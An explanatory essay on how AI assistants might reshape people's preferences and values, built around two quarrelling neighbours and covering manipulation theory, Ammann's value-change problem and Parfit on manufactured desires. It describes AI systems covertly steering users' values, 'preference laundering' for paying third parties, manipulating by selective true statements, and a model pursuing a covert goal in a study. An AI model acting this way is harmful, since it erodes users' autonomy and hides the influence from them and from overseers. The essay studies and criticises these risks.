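# How advanced AI could change what people want, including their appetite for conflict

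## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want, has mostly treated those wants as fixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that wants change constantly and that AI systems now help to change them. Talking to an assistant every day for years may change a person's tastes, ambitions, loyalties and moral standards. Some researchers and writers worry that powerful systems could change people's wants so much that they end up content and peaceful but without a real say in their future. The appetite for conflict, meaning the motives that make people willing to fight, compete or confront, is a special case. Many people would be glad to see humanity lose it, but people without it might be unable to resist whatever came next.

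A small example will help. Two neighbours, Ruth and Owen, disagree about where one garden ends and the other begins. The strip in dispute is a metre wide and they have quarrelled over it for years. They share an AI assistant, which could end the quarrel in four ways:

- (a) It could arrange a survey that shows where the line runs.
- (b) It could argue one of them round, say by showing Owen that a court case would cost more than the strip is worth.
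- (c) Over many months it could bring both of them to stop minding about boundaries, through the subjects it raises, the ones it lets drop and the remarks it greets with warmth.
- (d) It could recommend a treatment, imaginary for now, that ends their urge to quarrel.

All four options bring peace, but under (a) somebody loses the strip and probably resents it, and (b) may leave Owen resentful too. Options (c) and (d) leave both people happy, so anyone who judged the assistant by how its users felt a year later would rank those two highest.

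### Belief, preference, value and meta-preference

The four options change different things in Ruth's and Owen's minds. A belief is a state of mind about how the world is, such as Owen's conviction that the line runs behind the hedge. A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, such as Ruth's wanting the strip more than a quiet life. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same contrast, between states of mind that describe the world and states that concern how it ought to be. The survey changes only beliefs. Ruth can learn that the strip is Owen's and go on wanting it just as much. Option (b) also changes a belief, about legal costs, but this gives Owen a new preference, because he would now rather drop the case. He still cares about the same underlying things, his money and not being cheated.

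Preferences are hard to observe. Economists usually infer them from what people choose. Other researchers ask people what they want, but people misreport their wants and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Inference from behaviour has a deeper problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that an observer must add assumptions to infer from behaviour both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it. For example, Owen shouts over the hedge most mornings. Perhaps he enjoys it, or perhaps he wants peace but has a bad temper. His shouting fits both explanations, and the right way to help him depends on which is true.

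A value is a broad, lasting standard of what matters, and it guides many preferences at once. Ruth's sense of fairness affects what she wants done with the strip, how she votes and how she splits a restaurant bill. Kanwal and Tran use the word "preference" more widely, for four layers that can conflict with each other: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ruth's short-term want is to win this morning's argument, and her goal is to plant apple trees on the strip. Her identity is that of someone nobody pushes around, and one of her values is that people should keep to what is theirs. A survey decides whether she gets her apple trees, while option (c) alters the deeper layers, so its effects are unlikely to be limited to the strip. If Ruth stops minding about boundaries, she may also stop minding when her employer or the town council takes something from her.

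People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how their preferences may change. If Owen hates his temper and Ruth is rather proud of hers, the treatment in (d) would grant Owen's wish but remove something Ruth wants to keep. Owen could also want to be calmer and still refuse to let an assistant change him without his knowledge. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Owen's occasional wish to be a nicer man, for example, would not justify medicating him.

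In machine learning, a reward function is a rule for scoring outcomes that developers use to represent what a person wants. Training pushes a system towards whatever behaviour earns the highest score. If the score measures the neighbours' satisfaction, it is the same whether Ruth gets her strip or stops wanting it.

### The argument

The worry can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Outside influences can change human preferences, including the values behind them.
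2. AI systems will be able to make such changes, and either they or their operators will have a reason to.
3. Some of these changes will get round people's own judgement.
4. People who have changed in this way will not object.
5. So humanity could lose its say over its future without force and without visible harm.

The early steps resemble an argument by the researcher Nora Ammann. Her *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) holds that values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, she warns that AI systems may cause bad changes of value and may also prevent good ones. Suppose the assistant's profile of Ruth records that she cares about the hedge, so it tells her every morning what Owen has done to it. Without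 these updates, she might have let the matter go within a year or two. An assistant that keeps people's wants from changing is also influencing them, so a flat ban on changing anyone's preferences would address only part of the problem.

### Three routes

Premise 2 speaks of a reason to change people. It could come from training, from somebody's interests or from good intentions.

Training an AI system for user satisfaction or engagement can change what people want without anyone intending it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the European Union's AI law treats manipulation, describes the simplest version. A system learns what a user likes and adjusts how it interacts, the user's behaviour shifts in response, and preferences follow behaviour. This would happen even if the system gained nothing from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll,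 Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could gain, using a formal model in which changing the user can be part of the best-scoring behaviour. Training could move the neighbours' assistant towards (c) merely because calm users give good ratings. The remedy in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* is a ban on systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences, but on a plain reading, "purposefully" would exclude unintended changes like these from the ban.

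Deliberate influence requires someone who benefits from it. A property company that hopes to buy both gardens cheaply might pay the assistant's maker for help, because owners who don't mind about boundaries are easier to deal with. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering". Over a long interaction, the user's preferences come to include the system's objectives, so the system seems to be serving the user's own wishes. Advertisers and propagandists have always tried something similar, but they have to appeal to a crowd, whereas a model that has learned one person's values, biases and weak spots can tailor its approach to that person. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI companies could "brainwash" their users, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An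 AI might also try to change people for its own ends. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility of an AI that preserves humans but finds some of their psychological states abhorrent, and compares this to people altering a parasitic fly.

The well-meant improvement of human nature is option (d) on a large scale, and it has respectable precedents. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle, who thought moral education should shape desire through habit, to institutions that cultivate tolerance and self-control, and to public-health work that treats the wish to smoke as a proper target for change. Few people regard an ex-smoker as a victim, and a supporter can say the same of someone who has lost the appetite for quarrelling. If Ruth and Owen have soured ten years of their lives over a metre of ground,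 and if the appetite behind their quarrel also feeds feuds and wars, then leaving that appetite unchanged harms people too.

It is hard to say who decides which wants are faulty. Kanwal and Tran survey scholarship that includes feminist and critical race work on how unequal power shapes people's preferences, including their obedience. By that standard, a population that has lost its urge to object is also suspect, and the peaceable neighbours may need help more than the quarrelsome ones did.

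### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 is the safest of the four, though the evidence supports some versions of it better than others. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of findings, including that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its results as survival rates than as death rates, even though the odds are the same. People also tend to like something more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm view to begin with. These are shifts in passing or weakly held preferences, not in deep values like Ruth's sense of fairness. Values do change, and large surveys across countries find differences between generations. But the political scientist Ronald Inglehart explains those differences by arguing that conditions in youth form people's core values, and that a society changes as the young replace the old. If he is right, Ruth and Owen may be hard to shift at their age,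 and the more worrying case is a child who grows up with an assistant. So the argument needs evidence about deep values in adults, or about children, which experiments on framing can't supply.

Premise 2 combines a claim about ability with a claim about motive. Experiments that measure people's attitudes before and after they talk to an AI system provide evidence about ability. This evidence is stronger if the experiments include another measurement weeks later and cover values as well as opinions. On motive, the mathematics of training matters for the by-product route, and the incentives of companies and governments matter for deliberate influence. A practical reason for doubt is that giving people more of what they already like may be much easier than changing what they like, in which case training for satisfaction would mostly produce better service.

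The work on premise 3 is largely conceptual, because it requires distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, and acceptable changes of values from unacceptable ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which a person starts and generally welcomes, with manipulation, which an outside party carries out without permission. It agrees with Benn and Lazar that manipulation need not be secret. Ruth could know exactly how the assistant is influencing her and still give in, so a warning label on (c) would not make it harmless. Secrecy does add a separate wrong. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that hidden influence leaves people unable to correctly understand where their preferences came from. If the assistant's influence were hidden, Ruth might sincerely say next year that she stopped caring about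 the hedge because she grew up.

Premise 4 sets this worry apart from most others about technology. Complaints, lawsuits and lost elections usually reveal that something has gone wrong, but under this premise there would be none. Carroll and colleagues describe a user whose assistant soothes away her concern for her health and who ends up "truly satisfied". Experiments can show whether such satisfaction lasts, but whether it excuses what produced it is a question for moral philosophy. The premise is probably too strong, because some changes will wear off and Ruth's sister, who never used the assistant, may well object on Ruth's behalf.

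For the argument to extend from two neighbours to humanity, the changes must also reach a great many people and push them in roughly the same direction. The first condition is easier to meet, since Amodei says that some AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend a conclusion close to (5) on other grounds. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, with no takeover, as machines replace them in the work that made institutions depend on them. In that account people may notice and mind, but competition wears down those who resist, whereas preference change would remove the wish to resist. The two processes could reinforce each other, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing economic power to shape public opinion.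 Whether people who had changed in this way would still be free is a question for political philosophy. Research on the causes of violence bears on the more basic question of whether removing the appetite for conflict would bring peace at all.

By late 2026 a related dispute had become public, over whether humanity should hand its decisions to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people around the industry in San Francisco see this as one of the better outcomes. She objects that it would turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, answers that conflict between wills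 is often productive and that a permanent peace means permanent losers. The strip of garden supports his point in a small way. Once neither neighbour minds, it stays with whoever happened to be holding it, and the other has lost it for good.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, sees not building superintelligent AI as the only tolerable alternative to a handover. He also covers a November news report in which critics warned that a view common inside Anthropic could lead to forfeiting free will, a charge Amodei rejected. A handover of decisions differs from a change of preferences, because people who give up control may keep all their old wants and only lack the power to act on them. Under option (c), by contrast, the neighbours keep every right they had, including the right to call in a surveyor, but neither of them thinks of using it any more.

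## Persuasion, manipulation and preference change

Owen drops his claim to the strip under option (b) because the assistant has shown him what a court case would cost, and under option (c) because he no longer cares about the strip. A researcher who recorded only whether he went to court could not tell these cases apart. The researcher would also have to ask what changed in Owen and how it changed.

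Preference change is any alteration in what a person wants or values, whatever caused it. Persuasion and manipulation are methods of influence. Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons or evidence that the person can weigh and reject, while manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. An assistant could change someone's preferences by either method. It could also manipulate someone into a false belief without changing their deeper wants.

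In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They call the honest kind "rational persuasion", which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. They counted the manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved afterwards. They called this movement "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", because a change in someone's answers doesn't show which kind of influence caused it.

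Crossing the two questions gives twelve combinations. Only the last example is imaginary.

| What changes | Reasons | Pressure on a weakness | Repeated exposure | Direct action on the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A survey convinces Ruth that the strip is Owen's | A caller posing as Owen's daughter panics him into believing she needs money | Ruth hears a false rumour so often that she starts to believe it | A drug gives a patient the delusion that his neighbours are watching him |
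| Preference | Owen learns what a court case costs and would rather drop it | A guilt trip makes Ruth want to give up the strip | A year of hearing jazz at work gives someone a taste for it | A medicine dulls a drinker's craving for alcohol |
| Value | An argument about animal suffering convinces a farmer that cruelty to animals is wrong | A sect threatens a lonely recruit with exclusion until she puts obedience first | A child who grows up among feuds comes to put family honour above the law | The treatment in option (d) ends Ruth's attachment to standing up for herself |

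Persuasion belongs only in the "reasons" column. Manipulation is harder to place. Putting pressure on a person's weakness is a standard case, but exposure and brain treatments are manipulative only when someone uses them to bypass a person's judgement, as in option (c). A drinker who asks a doctor for the medicine is not being manipulated, and feuds can shape a child's values without anyone planning it.

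### Instrumental and final wants

A critic can object that the rows of the table overlap, because new beliefs nearly always change preferences. When Owen hears that it's going to rain, for example, he wants his umbrella. The critic can argue that if every conversation changes what people want, then preference change can't be a special danger, and a rule against it would also ban ordinary information such as weather forecasts.

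The usual reply distinguishes instrumental wants from final ones. An instrumental want is for something as a means to something else, as when Owen wants an umbrella to stay dry. A final want is for something for its own sake. Instrumental wants ought to change with beliefs, because if Owen learns that it won't rain, the umbrella no longer helps him stay dry. Final wants, and the values behind them, can stay the same when beliefs change.

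Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes the difference exact. It scores an option by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by the probability the person gives it. Suppose owning the strip is worth 10 to Owen, he thinks he has a 70% chance of winning in court, and he expects the case to cost him 4 on the same scale. Suing scores 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 and dropping the case scores 0, so he sues. Under option (b), he learns that the case would really cost 9. Suing now scores 7 − 9 = −2, so he drops the case. Under option (c), he still expects the case to cost 4, but the strip has come to be worth only 1 to him. Suing scores 0.7 × 1 − 4 = −3.3, so he also drops the case.

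Now suppose a cousin who is a lawyer offers to take Owen's case for a fee of 1. After option (b) he sues, because suing is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to him. After option (c) he doesn't, because it is worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. New facts can bring back an old preference when only the person's beliefs have changed, but they may not when the final want has gone.

The line between preferences and beliefs is less clear in real people than in the arithmetic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists this boundary as an open difficulty for anyone who models how an AI system influences its user. Ruth may want the strip for her apple trees, for its own sake, and because giving way would feel like defeat, without ever having separated these reasons.

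Any change in what someone wants can be described as finding a new way to satisfy an unchanged final want, if the final want is vague enough. A critic could therefore maintain that final wants never change, and that someone who comes to love jazz has merely discovered that it provides the enjoyment she always wanted. But this description leaves out the change people are worried about. Ruth wants a good life whether she stands up for herself or wants peace at any price. The critic is right that some cases are borderline, but the umbrella and option (c) are not.

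### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and honest argument, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to argue Tonya into doing what he wants. It lists ten things he might try next, including charming her, nagging her, making her feel guilty, and making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People could reasonably call any of the ten manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

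One view defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, though the power of such advertising is mostly a myth. But none of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from reasoning. She can think about the nagging and then give in. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would include too much. A good suit at a job interview is poor evidence of how someone will work, yet few people would call wearing one manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the case of testimony, where people often take a trusted person's word without deliberating but have not been manipulated.

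Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential version of this idea. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Guilt trips don't fit this definition well, because the victim usually notices them. Neither does Klenk's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know the trick. Klenk also mentions the "roach motel", a subscription so tiresome to cancel that people give up, even though they know what is happening.

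Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that none of these cases is manipulation. On this view, a person who sees the influence and still gives in was either coerced, because the influence was irresistible, or acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but Klenk objects on moral grounds that if manipulation must be hidden, the obvious remedy is to train victims to spot it, when the burden should fall on the manipulator. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats secrecy as a good warning sign of manipulation but not a reliable way to define it, which seems a sensible middle position.

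Others think of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. By these norms, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this way by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but rejects it. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample, because the parent isn't deceived about the phone or the teenager.

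If manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion, it is easy to explain why nagging can be manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug, though he isn't convinced he needs it, because his doctor has made it clear that refusing will upset her. But it is harder to explain on this account why Iago is manipulating Othello, since he can fool him with a planted handkerchief without pressuring him.

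Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle later argued that both work through a mistake, in which the victim either acquires a faulty state of mind or acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that any definition will work, and thinks influences merely resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

In Klenk's view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. He calls this indifference. The definition fits AI systems well because it requires no intention to trick anyone. Klenk admits that it might make every generative AI system manipulative by nature, and so be useless to a designer trying to build a better one. "Getting round or exploiting a person's judgement" is looser than any of these definitions, but it covers both Iago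 and the teenager.

Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. Cohen doubts that manipulation is even typically bad, because people use it every day to calm nerves and smooth over awkward moments. So a supporter of option (c) can grant that the assistant manipulates the neighbours and still defend the option, just as many people would defend an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that even justified manipulation is worse than an honest method that would have worked. Honest methods are available here, namely the survey and the argument about costs, though a supporter of (c) can point out that both may leave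 somebody resentful.

### Hard cases

If a doctor tells a smoker the true risks and the smoker quits, the doctor has persuaded him. His new preference for not smoking is instrumental, because it serves the long life he already wanted. Pictures of diseased lungs on the packet are harder to classify, since a smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such images "not obviously manipulative". One reason may be that they meet Noggle's norm for attention. If the smoker has avoided thinking about his lungs, the picture draws his attention to something that matters, and the fear it causes fits the facts.

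People's preferences often change without anyone trying to change them. A woman might come to love jazz, for example, after a year of hearing it at work. In the causal model of Franklin and colleagues, preferences respond to a person's surroundings, to what she finds easy and to what she already does. But suppose a streaming service had filled her playlists with jazz because the royalties were lower. Her taste would be the same and her pleasure just as real, but on Klenk's account the service would have manipulated her, because it chose its method without regard to whether she had any reason to listen to jazz.

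An advertisement that gives a car's price and fuel consumption offers reasons, though the choice of facts may be slanted. The Marlboro Man, the rugged cowboy of the cigarette advertisements, linked vitality to a product that causes lung cancer. That is manipulation if manipulation means trickery, but less clearly so if manipulation must be hidden, since everyone knew the cowboy was there to sell cigarettes. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence and argued that such critics vastly overestimate its power. Their dispute is partly about whether advertising works, but an advertisement that fails can still be an attempt at manipulation.

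Suppose a feed shows Owen only videos of neighbours making up. Every video is genuine, and nobody has made an argument or formed a plan about Owen. A program tried many selections and kept the ones that held his attention. Klenk still considers this manipulation, because the program selects for attention and ignores whether the videos show Owen any reasons. He makes a similar point about automated A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors and adopt the one that performs best. A website's owner can get a manipulative design this way without intending to trick anyone. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system could learn such behaviour even without a score to maximise, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

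Philosophers disagree about whether "manipulation" is the right word here. Some reserve it for beings with intentions and call similar influence from anything else "manipulation-like". Others would trace the fault to a designer who took too little care. The choice of word matters mainly for deciding who is to blame, since Owen's wants change in the same way whichever word is used.

The hardest case is an assistant that argues fairly but chooses which issues to discuss. Ruth asks whether to pursue her claim. The assistant gives her three points in favour and three against, all true and evenly worded, about money, stress and neighbourly feeling. It leaves out that in many countries a person who openly occupies land for long enough can become its legal owner. Although Ruth can weigh and reject each of the six points, she can't consider a rule that the assistant never raised. An assistant can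 manipulate someone with true statements in this way, by drawing their attention to matters less important than the ones it omits.

The same sentence can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. A filter that checks only for false or emotional wording would therefore miss a good deal of manipulation. A ban on lying also leaves room for covert influence. In one condition that Akbulut and colleagues tested, the model pursued a covert goal under instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

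The assistant has to leave some things out of its answers to Ruth, but nothing forces it to select for calm. Its maker might argue that leaving something out can't be wrong because every answer does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, with the example of a man on a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

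Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to show the person their reasons, and treating a gap as a sign of manipulation. Here, the missing point about ownership is such a gap. The check is demanding because somebody has to work out what Ruth's reasons are, and the result will often be a matter of degree. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defends the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation in theory but finds it hard to sustain in practice, because many conversations contain some of both.

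### Which changes people permit

A preference change can be unwelcome even when nobody manipulated the person. For example, a year in a different job might have given the jazz lover a taste for gambling. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. They define a preference broadly, as any conscious or unconscious mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so preference change includes shifts in habits and gut reactions.

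They offer no formal test of what is permissible, but their argument points to two conditions. The new preference should fit the person's meta-preferences, meaning that she is willing to be someone who wants this. The way it formed should also fit her "preference-change preferences", their term for her preferences about how her wants may change. Induced addiction and subliminal influence fail the second condition, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character meet it. By these standards, the treatment in option (d) could be permissible for Owen, who hates his temper, if he chose it knowing what it did. Option (c) would fail even for him if it happened without his knowledge, however much he liked the result.

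Looking at preferences also catches effects that a rule about behaviour would miss. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that a system can distort someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later. Ruth might lose interest in boundaries this year and, ten years from now, fail to defend one. A regulator who waited for the behaviour would be too late to connect it with the assistant.

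The framework has trouble with changes that people have no opinion about. The jazz lover never considered whether her workplace could alter her taste in music, and most people have no settled views on most of the ways their wants form. Her silence could count as permission or as refusal, and the same ambiguity applies to much everyday influence.

A more serious difficulty is that the standards are themselves preferences, so an assistant could change those too. It could first make Ruth relaxed about being influenced, and then anything it did next would be permissible by her own standards. Klenk imagines an AI system that alters its users' idea of manipulation until they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. He thinks designers and regulators should not simply revise their theory of manipulation to match. One remedy would be to judge the assistant by the standards Ruth held before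 she used it, but this would ignore any revisions she later made for good reasons. Ammann's test is instead whether Ruth could steer, question and reverse the change while it was happening.

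## When a change of values is legitimate, and whether later approval settles it

Ammann's test is part of a longer argument, which she calls the value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* bases this argument on three premises, about malleable values, legitimacy and the influence of AI. It concludes that developers must avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and blocking legitimate ones.

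### Ammann's three premises

Ammann calls values malleable mainly because nobody starts life with a view on everything, and people keep meeting things they had never imagined. Reliable contraception, for example, led people to form views about sex and marriage that their grandparents had no occasion to form. Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that such views were in people all along. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can stop people hurting each other. If either could have happened, saying that the adult's view was already there in the child explains nothing.

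This argument supports some changes of value better than others. Ammann's definition covers dropping an old value, gaining a new one and making an existing one more precise. Her reasoning about new situations mostly supports gaining and refining values. Under option (c), however, Ruth loses something she has cared about for years. People do lose values, for example through religious conversion, but the argument doesn't show how easily this happens.

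For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. A person judges by her values, so when they change, her standards change too, and it is unclear which standards should decide whether she has improved. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from politics, where people can accept the result of a fair election even if they think the winner is a bad choice.

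Ammann's main examples are about jazz. Daniel is so bored at a friend's jazz concert that he dozes off, but he suspects he is missing something. He listens closely for several weeks and eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but inside a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members feel the same. They end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann argues that Daniel directed the process and could have given up at any point, while the cult's methods took away Elsa's ability to slow, stop or redirect what was happening to her, even if she went to the first meeting freely.

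A third listener, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann finds this case unclear. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz either, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. Legitimacy therefore seems to come in degrees, and most effects that AI assistants have on people's values will probably resemble Finley's case more than Elsa's.

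AI can also keep people's values from changing. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses "value collapse" for what can happen when people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. Students who concentrate on grades pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, so they are less likely to notice that grades leave these out. AI systems could make this worse. A manager who reads job applications herself may come across an odd candidate and realise that she has been looking for the wrong thing. If an AI system screens the applications by her original criteria, she never sees that candidate. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a man's recorded tastes may keep him from finding a hobby that would have changed his tastes.

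Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Ammann explains why this can be a harm even though the man gets what he wants: people have often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds about it. By this standard, an assistant can wrong Ruth by keeping her grudge alive as well as by secretly dissolving it.

### What the criterion allows and forbids

Option (b) passes Ammann's test easily, because Owen can check the figures and ignore them if he likes. Option (c) fails because, although the neighbours could stop using the assistant at any time, they don't know there is anything to stop. Option (d) depends on the details. A daily tablet that Owen could give up after trying a calmer life for a week would pass, but a single irreversible operation would probably fail, even if Owen begged for it.

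The verdict on the operation is awkward because some worthwhile changes can't safely be stopped halfway. Having a child is irreversible and changes what most parents care about, yet hardly anyone thinks it illegitimate. Ammann grants that her test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow gave each person control over the change. She keeps the test because she fears that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes. A supporter of the button can object that people would go on dying in wars while everyone else made up their minds, and her reason for caution doesn't resolve that objection.

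Children are an even harder case, because a five-year-old can't direct or reverse her upbringing, and her parents shape her values long before she could object. Ammann names parenting and education as cases she has yet to test her account against. One possible amendment is to judge an upbringing by whether it leaves the child able to question it later. Most schools would pass this test and Elsa's cult would fail, but the amendment would mean dropping the requirement that people have control during the change.

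### Three rival tests

Other tests rely on the person's approval. Doctors ask for a patient's consent before treatment, while parents often count on their children's approval afterwards ("you'll thank me one day"). The philosopher John Christman thinks, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it. He adds that she must be thinking clearly, and that the influences behind the desire must not have impaired her ability to reflect on them.

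| Test | (b) The assistant tells Owen what a court case costs | (c) The assistant slowly changes both neighbours without their knowledge | (d) Owen asks for the treatment | (d) Ruth receives it without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She or he can steer and correct the change | Passes | Fails | Passes if he can stop or undo it | Fails |
| Approval beforehand | Passes if he agreed to hear arguments | Fails | Passes | Fails |
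| Approval afterwards | Uncertain, since he may stay resentful | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No rejection of the history | Passes | Depends on how far the change has gone | Passes | Depends on how far the change has gone |

Approval beforehand could mean approving the method or approving the result. Owen may have been willing to hear arguments while being sure that he would never drop the case. If he had to approve the result in advance, nobody could ever legitimately talk him out of anything, so the test is plausible only if he has to approve the method.

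Judging a change of values by later approval gives the oddest results, because it supports secret influence and treatment without consent and leaves only the honest argument in doubt.

To apply Christman's test to option (c), suppose someone shows Ruth a record of what the assistant has been doing. If she has changed only a little, she may be furious, and the anger may even revive her interest in the strip. If she has changed a lot, she may shrug, because she no longer minds being steered either. Christman's proviso about impaired reflection is meant to deal with such cases, but somebody has to decide whether Ruth's calm has damaged her judgement or is just what she is like now.

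### "They will be glad afterwards"

People constantly rely on later approval, often rightly. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and this seems a good reason to work. Her explanation is that working is the better choice, which is why she ought to do it and why she will be glad. Her gladness is evidence that working is better, much as a thermometer reading is evidence that a room is warm. But holding a match to the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, and option (c) may similarly produce approval without being the better choice.

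The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a famous example of a manufactured desire in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always be able to satisfy it in time, because you will have a lifetime supply.

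Parfit argues against the theory that a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose you are addicted to a drug that gives you no pleasure. Each morning you satisfy a desire for it that has a strength of 10, and your regret about being an addict counts for 3 against that. According to the theory, you gain 7 a day, or 2,555 a year, from taking a drug you wish you didn't need. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life better, and most readers agree. A system that scored itself by how many of its user's wants it met would have the same fault, because it could raise its score by creating wants that are easy to meet.

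Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it as a whole. You prefer not to be an addict, both before the first injection and after it, so on this view the drug does you no good. Parfit shows that it isn't enough to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have. People in great pain would rather not have the desire for their pain to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that pain can't be bad for them.

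Parfit's addict keeps regretting the addiction, so the example doesn't test later approval. A case Heathwood describes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* comes closer. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city you don't like, with friends you don't want and a career that bores you. You can never see your family or old friends again. He also gives you a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. The new life may well be better if each life is judged by the desires you would have in it, because your present life has its share of disappointments, but the offer is terrible judged by the desires you have now. Heathwood has defended a theory that judges each life by the desires within it, so option (c) has respectable philosophical support.

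Another difficulty is that people may be glad whatever happens. Parfit imagines that he could stay at home to read *King Lear* or go to a party, and would never regret either choice. If being glad of a choice proved it was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. Similarly, Ruth might be glad to have lost interest in the strip, but if she had fought for it and planted her apple trees, she might have been glad of that too.

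Parfit suggests comparing how strongly the person would feel in each case. That helps with a night at home, but it fails in an example from Harman. Mary has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she knows she shouldn't have one. If she had one anyway, she would love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible. Parfit's comparison therefore favors having the child, even though that is the worse choice.

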